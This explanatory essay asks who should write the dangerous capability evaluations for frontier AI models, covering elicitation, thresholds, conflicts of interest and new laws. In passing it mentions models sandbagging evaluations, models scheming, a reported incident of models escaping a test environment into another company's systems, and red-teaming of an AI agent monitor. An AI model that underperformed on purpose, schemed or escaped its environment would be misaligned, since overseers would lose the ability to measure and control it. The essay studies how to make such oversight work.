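# Should AI developers help write the dangerous capability evaluations their models are graded on?

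## What a dangerous capability evaluation consists of and who writes it now

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network, even if it normally wouldn't. The developer (the company that trains the model) usually runs these tests before release. A worrying result can delay the release or commit the developer to extra safeguards, which cost money and inconvenience ordinary customers.

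The developer's staff know best how to draw out the model's full abilities, so a test written without them may miss some of them. But they also work for a company that gains when the test is weak or the threshold for counting a model as dangerous is high. An evaluation has several parts, which different people could write, and how to weigh these two facts depends on the part.

### One evaluation, part by part

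Take an invented case. A developer has finished training a model and wants to know whether it would help someone make a biological weapon.

Work starts with a threat model, a description of who could cause which harm with the model, and by what steps. Here the "who" is one person with a biology degree and little laboratory experience, and the harm is an outbreak of a known disease. The authors of the threat model divide the project into stages and ask where such a person would get stuck. They settle on troubleshooting: experiments fail for reasons that textbooks leave out, and a novice cannot tell why. Everything afterwards hangs on that judgement. Had they worried about a well-funded group instead of a loner, they would need a different test. A developer can write a threat model, and so can a university group or a government. Governments have one clear advantage. Detailed work of this kind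 often needs highly sensitive information about paths to harm and the people who might take them, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* points out. (The institute, a government body, published it before February 2025, under its old name of AI Safety Institute.)

The next part is the capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards or blocks release. In the invented case, the threshold is troubleshooting as well as an experienced virologist. Choosing a threshold takes some science, but it also determines how much risk other people will bear, and people can have a view on that without inside knowledge of the model. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, 27 countries and the EU recognised that governments have a significant role in setting thresholds, but in practice developers set them.

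The task suite is the set of questions or tasks that make up the evaluation, with their scoring rules. Suppose it consists of 200 written questions, each describing a failed experiment on a harmless organism and asking what went wrong. The harmless organism stands in for a dangerous one, which would be unsafe to test, and somebody has to show that skill with the harmless organism carries over to the dangerous one. Written questions are the cheapest option, but there are others. The AI Security Institute also sets models long tasks to carry out on a computer, has experts probe them by hand, and runs studies that compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. Its staff warn against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone. Writing the task suite requires virologists more than machine learning engineers, and the virologists need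 not work for an AI developer.

Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Released models tend to refuse questions about dangerous pathogens, so testers want a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer every request, which only the developer can supply. They build a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and retries during a task, then adjust prompts and tools until the answers stop improving or time runs out. If they stop too soon, they leave an elicitation gap, the difference between what the test measured and what the model could do with stronger elicitation. Under-elicitation means doing too little of this work, by accident or on purpose, so that the score understates the model's ability. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation, which a developer can arrange or a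 model can do by itself. The developer's engineers have a more obvious head start in elicitation than in any other part of the evaluation.

Scoring requires judgment. Evaluators write a rubric for each question, listing what a correct answer must contain, and often have another AI model grade the answers after checking its grading against human experts. They also need a human baseline, so they give the questions to virologists, who average 50%. That baseline depends on which virologists they choose, how much time they allow, and whether they permit internet use.

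The number of attempts allowed also affects the result. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of answering any given question correctly, and that its attempts are independent. Scored on one attempt, it gets about 30%, well below the experts. If the testers allow three attempts and count a question as solved when any of them is right, the expected score is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, well above the experts. The change in scoring rule alone turns a pass into a fail, and a reader who sees only the final percentage can't tell that this happened. Three attempts make sense if the person in the threat model could try all three suggested fixes in the laboratory and see which one works, while a single attempt makes sense if a wrong suggestion would end the project. A fair comparison would also account for how many attempts the virologists had.

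Interpretation turns the score into a statement about the model. A developer whose model scores 30% would like to make a rule-out claim, meaning that the model lacks the dangerous ability. To support it, the developer has to argue that stronger elicitation would not have raised the score to 50%, and that the 200 questions cover the ways in which the model could help. Coverage is hard to show. The AI Security Institute found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area was not enough to judge how much the model might help in others. The institute says it aims to define in advance which results would count as above a threshold. That would remove much of the discretion from this step, but only if the definition is good.

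The last step is to decide whether to release the model, release it with extra safeguards, or hold it back. Executives at the developer normally decide, and they can act on advice from outsiders. A regulator with the right powers could decide for them.

### Several jobs under one name

Developing an evaluation involves several jobs, though people in the field speak of it as one. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, lists working out the risks and turning them into questions that a test can answer, compiling the tasks, building the elicitation method, and drawing up the criteria for judging the results. The invented evaluation needs someone who knows how would-be attackers behave, a group of virologists, engineers who know the model, and someone willing to answer publicly for the level of risk. There is no particular reason they should all work for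 the same employer.

Writing a test, running it and interpreting the result are hard to separate. An engineer who is tuning prompts for the biology questions must repeatedly run the model on biology questions to see whether the prompts work, and so has more or less run the test by the time the elicitation method is ready. Thurnherr and colleagues write that a team that tailors elicitation by hand to a particular model may need as much access to it as the team that conducts the evaluation. They add that interpreting the results accurately can require extensive knowledge of how the test was built. For example, someone looking at a score of 30% needs to know how many attempts the model had, whether its search tool worked, and which questions the test's writers threw out as faulty.

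The AI Security Institute tunes its elicitation on one set of tasks and scores the model on another. This is standard practice in machine learning and keeps the tuning from inflating the score, but it doesn't correct a badly placed threshold or tasks that fail to measure the capability in question. An outsider who only runs someone else's test still relies on their choice of threshold and tasks.

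### The reversed incentive

A developer wants a high score on an ordinary benchmark, such as a set of programming problems, because customers and investors look at the score. If a fault in the harness cut off the model's longer answers, the score would be lower than the team expected, and someone would look for the cause and fix it within the week.

If the same fault occurs in the biology evaluation, the score comes out low without anyone cheating. A low score lets the release go ahead on time, so nobody has a pressing reason to look for a problem. Most common testing mistakes lower the score, including weak prompts, broken tools, too few attempts, and refusals that the grader marks as ignorance. Developers track down these mistakes on benchmarks because low scores there hurt them. A developer that wanted a weak result on a dangerous capability evaluation could get one by doing less work,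 without rigging anything.

The score can also come out too high if test questions have leaked into the training data or if the testers tune on the questions they later score. The developer has a strong reason to investigate these errors, because a false alarm costs it money.

If a model solves a hard troubleshooting problem that it has not seen before, the result shows that it can, but a failure shows only that it failed with that prompt, those tools and that many tries. A high score on a dangerous capability evaluation is therefore fairly good evidence even when it comes from a hurried team. The strength of a low score, which the developer needs for its rule-out claim, depends on how hard the team tried to get the model to succeed.

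The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) commits developers who sign the Code to giving their evaluation teams enough engineering support to find the software bugs and refusals that "might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". They must also elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could. This is a sensible minimum, but someone still has to judge what those misusers could manage.

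Several things weaken this incentive. Developers employ people who took the job because they worry about these risks. If a company clears a model that then helps someone cause an outbreak, it faces lawsuits and disgrace. A high score on hacking tasks can also attract customers in the security business. Thurnherr and colleagues treat the conflict of interest as serious, but think its size depends partly on how severe the risk is and whether outsiders can verify the result. Still, the delay from a high score is certain and immediate, while the disaster that a low score might hide is uncertain and may never be traced to the test.

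### Who does the work in late 2026

Developers write the thresholds, and most of the tests, under their own safety frameworks. These are company policies, published under various names, for identifying and handling catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The best, Anthropic's, scored 34%, and the median was 18%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often rely on words like "severe" without a measurable definition. Most used phrases like "may consider" to keep discretion over big decisions such as pausing development, and left it unclear who has the final say. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, and the scores reflect what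 companies have promised in writing, which may be more or less than what they do. But the written policies matter a good deal here because they contain the thresholds.

The same frameworks leave outside testing to the developer's discretion. Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI provides for independent third-party evaluation "when available and feasible" (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

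Two government institutes also work on evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute designs and runs its own, some of them before a model's release by arrangement with the developer, and has published its evaluation software, Inspect, for others to build on. In its early account of this work, its staff thought the science was too new for an independent evaluation to certify a model as safe. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the federal standards agency NIST and was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. The two institutes began joint testing under their earlier names. CAISI also works with developers by voluntary agreement.

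The remaining outsiders are private third-party evaluators, which design, run or review tests of a developer's models. Two of the better known are METR, which concentrates on what models can do autonomously, and SecureBio, which works on biological risk. According to Charnock and colleagues, such evaluators have mostly tested models through an external interface before deployment, sometimes using a helpful-only version.

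In 2026 a few of these outsiders got more access. One METR employee spent three weeks in March attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August staff from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting more such visits. The visits are a real advance in outside scrutiny, but the visitors examined how a developer controls the models it uses internally. They did not write the biology test or choose its threshold. How independent any of these outsiders can be of the companies that let them in is a separate question.

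### What the rules require

Lawmakers have begun to include outside evaluation in their rules, and the EU has gone furthest. Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code of Practice, a developer must have qualified, independent external evaluators evaluate its model, in addition to doing its own evaluations. A developer is exempt if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been found acceptable. It is also exempt if it searches for evaluators early and properly, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. In that case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

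The Code specifies who conducts some of the tests, but not who writes them. Outsiders have room to write their own, since they are to be given time to design, debug and analyse evaluations as well as run them. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most cases. That is longer than the one to two weeks in the AI Security Institute's early estimates for a standard round of testing, though the Institute put the most intensive kind at several weeks. The developer also may not store or analyse the model's inputs and outputs from an outside test without the evaluators' permission. This helps an outsider keep a held-out set, meaning test tasks that the developer never sees. But the developer still defines, in its own framework, the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

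Signing the Code is voluntary. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a developer may show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act, the binding EU law behind the Code. It adds that from 2 August 2026 the European Commission can enforce the Act's rules for these models by demanding information or access, or by recalling a model.

American state law works mainly through disclosure. The first such law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a set amount of computing power. These developers must publish a framework describing, among other things, the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" and their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also report, with each new model,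 how much third-party evaluators were involved. On the plain wording, a developer could comply without involving any, as long as it disclosed that.

One provision gives developers some reason not to test carelessly. It bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and this exception might well cover statements based on tests that under-elicited a model's capabilities merely through lack of effort.

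The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, closely follows the Californian model. It has nearly the same list, and the developer again defines its own thresholds and describes its use of third parties. A developer that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Enforcement begins in January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. These penalties hold a developer to the test it promised, but they don't require that test to be good, and a developer is less likely to break its promise if the promise is vague.

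Illinois became the first state to require independent third-party audits of large AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a large developer must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's section on safety frameworks, which includes the duty to follow the framework it has published.

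So the auditor checks compliance. If the developer in the invented case had said in its framework that it would score the biology questions on one attempt, and had then done so, the auditor could find it compliant. The law does not require the auditor to rerun the test with three attempts or to ask whether troubleshooting was the right thing to test.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary federal agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) of Axios summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally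 Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) lists four layers of protection: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The list does not include writing the tests.

The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. American developers will therefore have auditors about a year before Illinois requires them. The developers will have written most of the thresholds and task suites already in place when the auditors start.

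## Four answers and the reasons given for them

Almost everyone who writes about dangerous capability evaluations wants outsiders to take some part in them, but they disagree about how much the developer should write. One answer is that developers should write the evaluations and outsiders should confirm them. A second is that developers should not help write them at all. A third is that developers should help with elicitation but leave the tasks and thresholds to others. A fourth is that public bodies should write the tests for the gravest risks. Few authors hold any of these answers without qualification, and some are cited in support of more than one.

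### Developers write, outsiders confirm

The fullest case for this answer is *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum holds that outside assessments complement a developer's internal testing but do not replace it, because internal teams have deep knowledge of the system and its development. The developer decides when to bring in outsiders and how much they examine.

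The Forum gives outsiders three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. Confirmation means checking the evaluation the developer ran. In the invented biology evaluation, an outsider could put the same 200 questions about failed experiments to the model again, with the same prompts and rubric. They could also review the design, asking whether troubleshooting is what stops a novice, or review the argument, asking whether a score of 30% supports the claim that the model lacks the ability.

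The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that these checks have limits. A faithful rerun may need a near-identical version of the model and the exact prompts, which are often hard to get. A review of the design cannot catch a bug that appears only when the test runs, and a review of the argument depends on documents that may not match what the company does. Still, even a modest check is worth having, because reruns often find coding errors, biased scoring, or results that change substantially with small changes in the prompt.

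For robustness, outsiders test the same safety claim by their own methods. METR, for example, has its own task suites for autonomous AI research, and Apollo Research, another private evaluator, has tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. A conclusion is more secure when several parties reach it by different methods. The Forum thinks this deeper work may be worthwhile for models near or past a capability threshold, and that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far below one. But the developer's own test usually determines how far below the threshold a model appears to be, so an under-elicited model would seem to need only targeted confirmation.

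In supplementation, outsiders give the developer's internal team extra help. For example, biosecurity specialists might design a threat model and a set of tests for the company to use. Outsiders therefore write some evaluations, but the developer decides which to commission and how much weight to give them. The Forum also concedes that outsiders may be particularly helpful in classified or highly specialised areas, where a developer may lack the data or the expertise.

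The practical case for leaving the writing to developers rests on expertise, access, time and money. An article in Fortune (2026) says that most expertise in frontier AI safety sits inside the companies, even though the article backs a bill that would require independent checks. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators often get limited use of the model, limited information and little time, which can make their work less rigorous. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get days with a model instead of weeks, and that good tests of hacking skill are becoming too expensive to build as they use more computing power.

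A developer, by contrast, has the model, the computers and the engineers in place on the day training ends. But developers decide how much access and time outsiders get, and could therefore change much of what this argument describes. The point about money is harder to answer.

Expertise also helps only if the developer uses it, and a company can employ the best engineers for this work but assign them to something else. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, an essay on the published results of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, accuses all three of under-eliciting their own models and of sharing too little for outsiders to tell how bad the problem is.

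Under a stricter version of this answer, the developer would still write the test but could not rely on it until someone else had validated it. Stelling and colleagues gave one developer's framework a score of 25% for outside vetting of its evaluation protocols. They suggested making the vetting compulsory, naming the organisations that would do it, and having them validate the protocols instead of just offering input.

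### Keep developers out of the writing

Critics of the present arrangement think AI companies should not write the tests their own models are graded on. In October 2024 Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told an online workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that Chowdhury was concerned about both bias and usefulness. The concern about usefulness applies even if every company is honest, because when each writes its own tests, the results are hard to compare and may not carry over to other settings.

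Two years later, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposed a system to keep these roles apart. Lawmakers would decide which uses of AI need an independent check, and standards bodies would set the criteria. Before any testing, a licensed evaluator would write a plan specifying the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence required. Companies would pay into a common fund, and the fund's administrator would choose the evaluator. A company could dispute the findings or object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest, but it could not choose a more lenient one. If it withheld information, the evaluator could report that the evidence was insufficient. This would be a considerable change for dangerous capability evaluations, because a developer could not secure a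 finding that its model lacks a capability by leaving gaps in the evidence.

Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the institutions in this plan do not exist yet. They also put the average gap between a leading developer's releases at about two months, which leaves little time for bids, plans, tests and appeals. California took a first step in September 2026 with SB 813, a law that lets a state agency designate independent evaluators but does not require developers to use them.

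Kalkar and colleagues argue that an evaluator can be formally independent and still work largely on developers' terms if developers have already decided which harms count. They cite a draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress. Under it, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Their main complaint is that the bill leaves out everyday harms, which are a separate subject. But their point also applies to catastrophic harms, because whoever defines the harms that count decides much of what the tests will look for before anyone writes a question.

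*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest statement on who should write the tests. It says auditors should choose the metrics, decide how to elicit the ability being tested, and set the criteria for success or failure. It warns that if auditors may only validate the company's chosen approach, or must keep to a narrow scope, the company can formally meet its commitments while serious risks go unexamined. This position conflicts directly with confirmation as developers describe it.

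The same proposal still gives the company some role. Its own commitments can feed into the criteria, it can correct factual errors, and it cooperates with the auditors in spotting models that sandbag. Some of the proposal's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and similar organisations, which could expect more work if the proposal succeeded. That is no reason to dismiss it, but a reader who gives the Frontier Model Forum less weight because of its membership should do the same here to some degree.

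Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) state the principle most strictly in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*. They argue that a company's evaluation of itself lacks credibility, even if it is sophisticated and open, because the evaluator and the evaluated are the same. They compare this to companies auditing their own accounts and drug firms approving their own drugs. The second comparison is less helpful than it looks, since drug firms help design the trials on which regulators base their approval.

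Goldfarb and colleagues also offer some evidence that outsiders can write good criteria. They interviewed experts to draw up standards for judging how AI models report the news, and two other experts then applied the standards to new examples. Their agreement on source quality was 0.83 and 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers' firm builds evaluations of this kind. The result supports letting outsiders write scoring rules, but because judging a news answer takes little elicitation, it has almost no bearing on whether they could draw out a model's full ability to break into a network.

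People sometimes cite *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, on this side of the argument. The report says that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of their technology, and that third parties have three strengths: there are thousands of them, their backgrounds are more varied than those of a developer's staff, and they have no commercial tie to the company. But its motto is "trust but verify", and it treats developers' expertise as valuable and does not propose barring them from writing tests. The argument from numbers also works best for products that anyone can use, such as a released chatbot, because nobody would give thousands of volunteers a helpful-only model and a set of questions about pathogens.

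Even the strictest of these proposals needs the developer to hand over the model and explain how it works. The proposals would take away the developer's say over what the test includes and what counts as a worrying result.

### Divide the work

The best argument for dividing the work is that some kinds of developer influence on an evaluation are much more dangerous than others. When a developer helps with elicitation, by showing outsiders how to get more out of its model, the measured ability should rise or stay the same. But a developer that chooses the tasks or the threshold can let a capable model pass. It therefore makes sense to accept the developer's help with elicitation and refuse its help with the rest, and this argument doesn't require much trust in the developer.

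OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes what the developer's share of the work could be. The company gives outside evaluators guidance on getting the strongest performance from its models. It asks them to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent, because the model alone lacks the tools users are likely to have. It provides records of the model's intermediate reasoning when evaluators need to look for sandbagging. It calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure" and says evaluators should report a score as a lower bound if performance is still improving when they have done all they can.

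A developer could still hand over a mediocre harness and let outsiders believe it was the best available. OpenAI describes Codex as a floor, and outsiders should treat it as one.

OpenAI also looks to outsiders for knowledge it lacks. Stanford HAI reports that at the 2024 workshop, OpenAI's Lama Ahmad described partnerships with government institutes as a source of subject expertise. But the playbook contains no offer to give up the company's own tasks or thresholds, so OpenAI supports only half of this answer. Support for the other half comes from Brundage and colleagues, who want auditors to set the criteria, and from the governments that claimed a role at the Seoul summit in setting thresholds.

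Elicitation is hard to separate cleanly from the rest of the evaluation. OpenAI recommends testing with the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use. But how much such a user would spend is an assumption about attackers, so it belongs to the threat model. In the invented biology evaluation, allowing three attempts instead of one raised the expected score from 30% to about 66%. An engineer could call the number of attempts a detail of elicitation, while a biosecurity expert could call it an assumption about the novice in the laboratory. The biosecurity expert has the stronger case. If the developer's engineers choose the number by default, they are in effect helping to set the threshold.

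### Public bodies write the tests for the gravest risks

One reason for public authorship is that governments hold sensitive information, and a test writer without it might ask about the wrong things. Another is accountability, because officials who write too easy a test for biological weapons must answer to ministers and legislators, while a private evaluator answers mainly to its clients. The UK AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, also says in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that independent evaluations often have legitimacy because the evaluator has no conflict of interest, "including in choosing which risks to evaluate for". It makes this point about both governments and other third parties.

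Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, partly answers the question in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposes a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation. Powerful models would have to be tested by a qualified third party in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects, but Amodei does not say who would write the tests. An earlier Anthropic policy statement asked for broadly trusted tests and for legitimate third parties to administer them, but it does not say who would write them either.

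The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, comes closer to having a public body write the evaluations. Under the bill, federally licensed evaluators would assess the largest developers every six months. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it would also have CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, develop evaluation frameworks and standards.

The usual objection is that governments are not good enough at this. Amodei notes that regulators often lack the information they need, Goldfarb and colleagues say they rarely have the expertise to design criteria, and Brundage and colleagues warn against relying entirely on governments for technical skill, capacity and agility. These worries are fair in general but weakest for biological weapons, about which governments know things that hardly anyone else does.

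The reasons for involving developers are much stronger for loss of control, meaning a model that acts against its operators and resists correction. Governments have nothing like the secret knowledge about this risk that they have about some others, and most of the evidence is inside the companies. Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to make or verify rigorous claims about it. The case for having governments write the evaluations therefore varies a good deal, even among the gravest risks.

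### The Oxford memo

In a memo published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in January 2025, Thurnherr and colleagues compare four ways to develop an evaluation and try to say when each kind of author is appropriate.

| Who develops the evaluation | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute | Independence, information security, access to classified information | Takes a lot of resources; does not help other evaluators to develop |
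| A government institute with contracted experts | Specialised expertise, easier oversight, access to classified information | Takes a lot of resources; requires coordination |
| Third parties, with funding from institutes or AI companies | More evaluators, replication, freedom to experiment | Less quality control and public accountability |
| The AI company | High expertise at reasonable cost | Conflict of interest, less quality control and oversight |

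The choice depends on eight criteria. Four concern the risk: how rare the necessary subject knowledge is, whether the work needs classified information, how urgent it is, and whose incentives favour preventing the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it needs, what it costs, what technical skill it takes, and how easily someone else can verify that it works. The memo announces nine criteria but lists only these eight.

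The memo's argument from urgency is that if serious harm could come soon and no adequate test exists, whoever can write one fastest should do so. Its argument from incentives is that government should do more when preventing a harm is important but companies and third parties both have other motives. Third parties may have such motives because they depend on repeat business from the companies they test.

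Test writers need more access to a model when elicitation has to be tailored to that model. They also need more access when the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Attackers could then retrain the model for their own purposes, so the test writers must be able to retrain it too.

The sorting has two steps. The first is to identify which actors could develop the evaluation, given the knowledge, clearances, access and money it requires. The second is to choose the most suitable of them, based on how quickly each could produce an effective evaluation and whether each is independent enough, given how much it matters to prevent this harm. If a capable actor's interests differ from the public's, the choice also depends on whether a public body could detect an evaluation that did not work, and how long that would take.

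The memo then considers three cases. One is an evaluation that tests whether a model gives detailed instructions for developing advanced biological weapons. Testers with nearly full access to the model's internals try to break through its safeguards, and writing the test could require classified information. The memo concludes that government institutes and related public bodies should develop this evaluation in-house.

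The second biological case concerns the help a model can give using unclassified information. Testers measure this with a human uplift study, which compares people with and without the model. The study takes knowledge of biology but no special access to the model. Here public bodies should fund several third parties, and perhaps also require AI companies to develop some evaluations that others can verify. The recommendation is the same for the cyber case, which concerns misuse that testers can probe through the model's ordinary inputs and outputs. There are experts inside and outside government, and much of the information is unclassified.

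All three cases involve large risks to the public, so severity alone is not a reason for government to write an evaluation. The government case differs because it requires classified information and deep access. The memo therefore endorses government authorship more narrowly than one might expect. It also warns against exaggerating the need for security clearances, since much biological testing concerns harmless skills such as troubleshooting, which the invented evaluation tests.

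### Where the memo's criteria conflict

For detailed weapons instructions, the developer has the best access to the model, while the government has the independence and the clearances. The memo assigns the work to the government. A public body can require a company to share access, or can send people to work on the company's servers. Clearing a company's evaluation team is harder, and private firms cannot see the most sensitive material at all. This implies a sensible rule that if one actor can obtain what it lacks and another cannot, the first should do the work.

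Urgency and independence are harder to reconcile. Suppose a new model is a month from release and shows surprising skill at a dangerous task for which nobody has a decent test. The urgency criterion favours whoever can write a test fastest, very likely the developer, which already has the model, while the incentive criterion favours the government because the harm would be severe.

The memo does not rank the criteria. In discussing the uplift study, it leaves the choice to decision-makers, who must judge how urgent the evaluation is and how much they care about preventing the harm. Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is not a detailed algorithm. That is reasonable for a first attempt, but the conflict it leaves unresolved is now common. Amodei describes serious cyber risk from frontier models as already present. Urgency therefore matters more in the cyber case than it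 did in January 2025, and it may now favour the developer.

The question about verification comes closest to breaking the tie. A conflict of interest matters less if a public body would soon notice that an evaluation did not work. On that basis, the memo leaves open the option of requiring companies to write biological and cyber tests, despite the size of the risks. But it does not show that a public body would notice the failure in any of its cases.

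The memo also sorts whole evaluations, though it notes that developing one involves several jobs. Its criteria work at least as well when applied to each job. For the hypothetical biology evaluation, a government institute would develop the threat model, outside virologists would write the questions, and the developer would give at least some advice on elicitation. Applied this way, the criteria give stronger support for dividing the work than the memo's verdicts do.

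### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much delay people should accept for a smaller chance of disaster. Much of it is about facts, and someone who changed their mind about the facts below should probably change their answer too.

- **How much does a developer's knowledge raise the score?** If outsiders get nearly the same result without it, keeping developers out costs little. If they fall far short, a fully independent test could clear a dangerous model.
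- **Can outsiders tell when a developer has under-elicited its model?** Letting developers write the tests is safe only if they can. The Oxford memo's willingness to use company tests depends on the same thing.
- **How far can the choice of tasks and threshold favour the developer when everyone runs the test properly?** A perfect rerun of a lenient test gives the same lenient result, so confirmation is worth much less if the answer is "a long way".
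- **Would outside evaluators write a harder test than the developer?** They might not, if they rely on the developer for access or income.
- **Can government institutes get the staff and access they need, in time?** Public authorship would otherwise produce good tests for models that are already on sale.
- **Can developers help with elicitation without learning the test questions or settling the attacker's budget?** If they cannot, dividing the work gives them back much of the influence it was meant to remove.

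## How much a developer's knowledge changes the measured result

Elicitation techniques range from rewording a prompt to retraining the model. For some, the developer knows things that nobody else does, while for others an outsider mainly needs money, time or the right version of the model.

### Prompts

The easiest technique is to change the instructions. An evaluator can clarify an ambiguous question, put it in a format the model handles well, or turn up the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it answers. Nine countries and the EU cooperate on testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *Best Practice* guide tells evaluators to make these changes using separate questions from the ones they report results on. It suggests two to five questions for exploring by hand, 70–80% for tuning, and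 20–30% for the final score.

That leaves few questions for the score in a small test. In the invented biology evaluation, 40 to 60 of the 200 would remain. A score of 30% on 50 questions has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, twice what it would be on all 200. If the developer gave the outsiders a prompt it had already tuned on other questions, they could keep more of their own questions for the score.

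Sharing a developer's knowledge of its model with outside evaluators should be easy. The developer's staff have seen the model fail in many small ways and know which formats it was trained on, but most of what they know about prompting would fit in a few pages of notes.

### Tools and the harness

The harness can matter far more than the wording. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory bug) in CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests from Meta. Google security researchers working on Project Naptime then gave the same model a new harness, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite the case as a clear example of under-elicitation. Neither Meta nor Google trained GPT-4 Turbo, which is OpenAI's model, so the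 case also bears on whether outsiders can elicit a model's capabilities well.

Developers have an advantage because they can train a model and build its harness together. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses of this kind, but both are available to the public, so outsiders can use them without knowing how the developers built them.

### Memory on long tasks

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long hacking task soon exceeds the limit. Compaction frees space by replacing the earlier steps with a summary that the model writes. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack, when the harness used compaction. A harness without compaction would therefore produce scores that understate what some models can do.

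An outsider who didn't know this could badly underrate GPT-5.5, but OpenAI can tell them in a sentence. The technique is public, and Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's free evaluation software, includes a version of it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used that version, set to start once the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write.

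### Token budget

Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens a model may use on each task. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. OpenAI points out in its advice to evaluators that when AISI raised the cap from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher cap.

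The 59% is a relative gain, not a gain of 59 percentage points. AISI published that figure before testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 of the 32 steps with up to 100 million tokens. That is 50%, so Opus 4.6 could not have gained 59 points. A 59% relative gain ending at 16 steps would have started at about 10.

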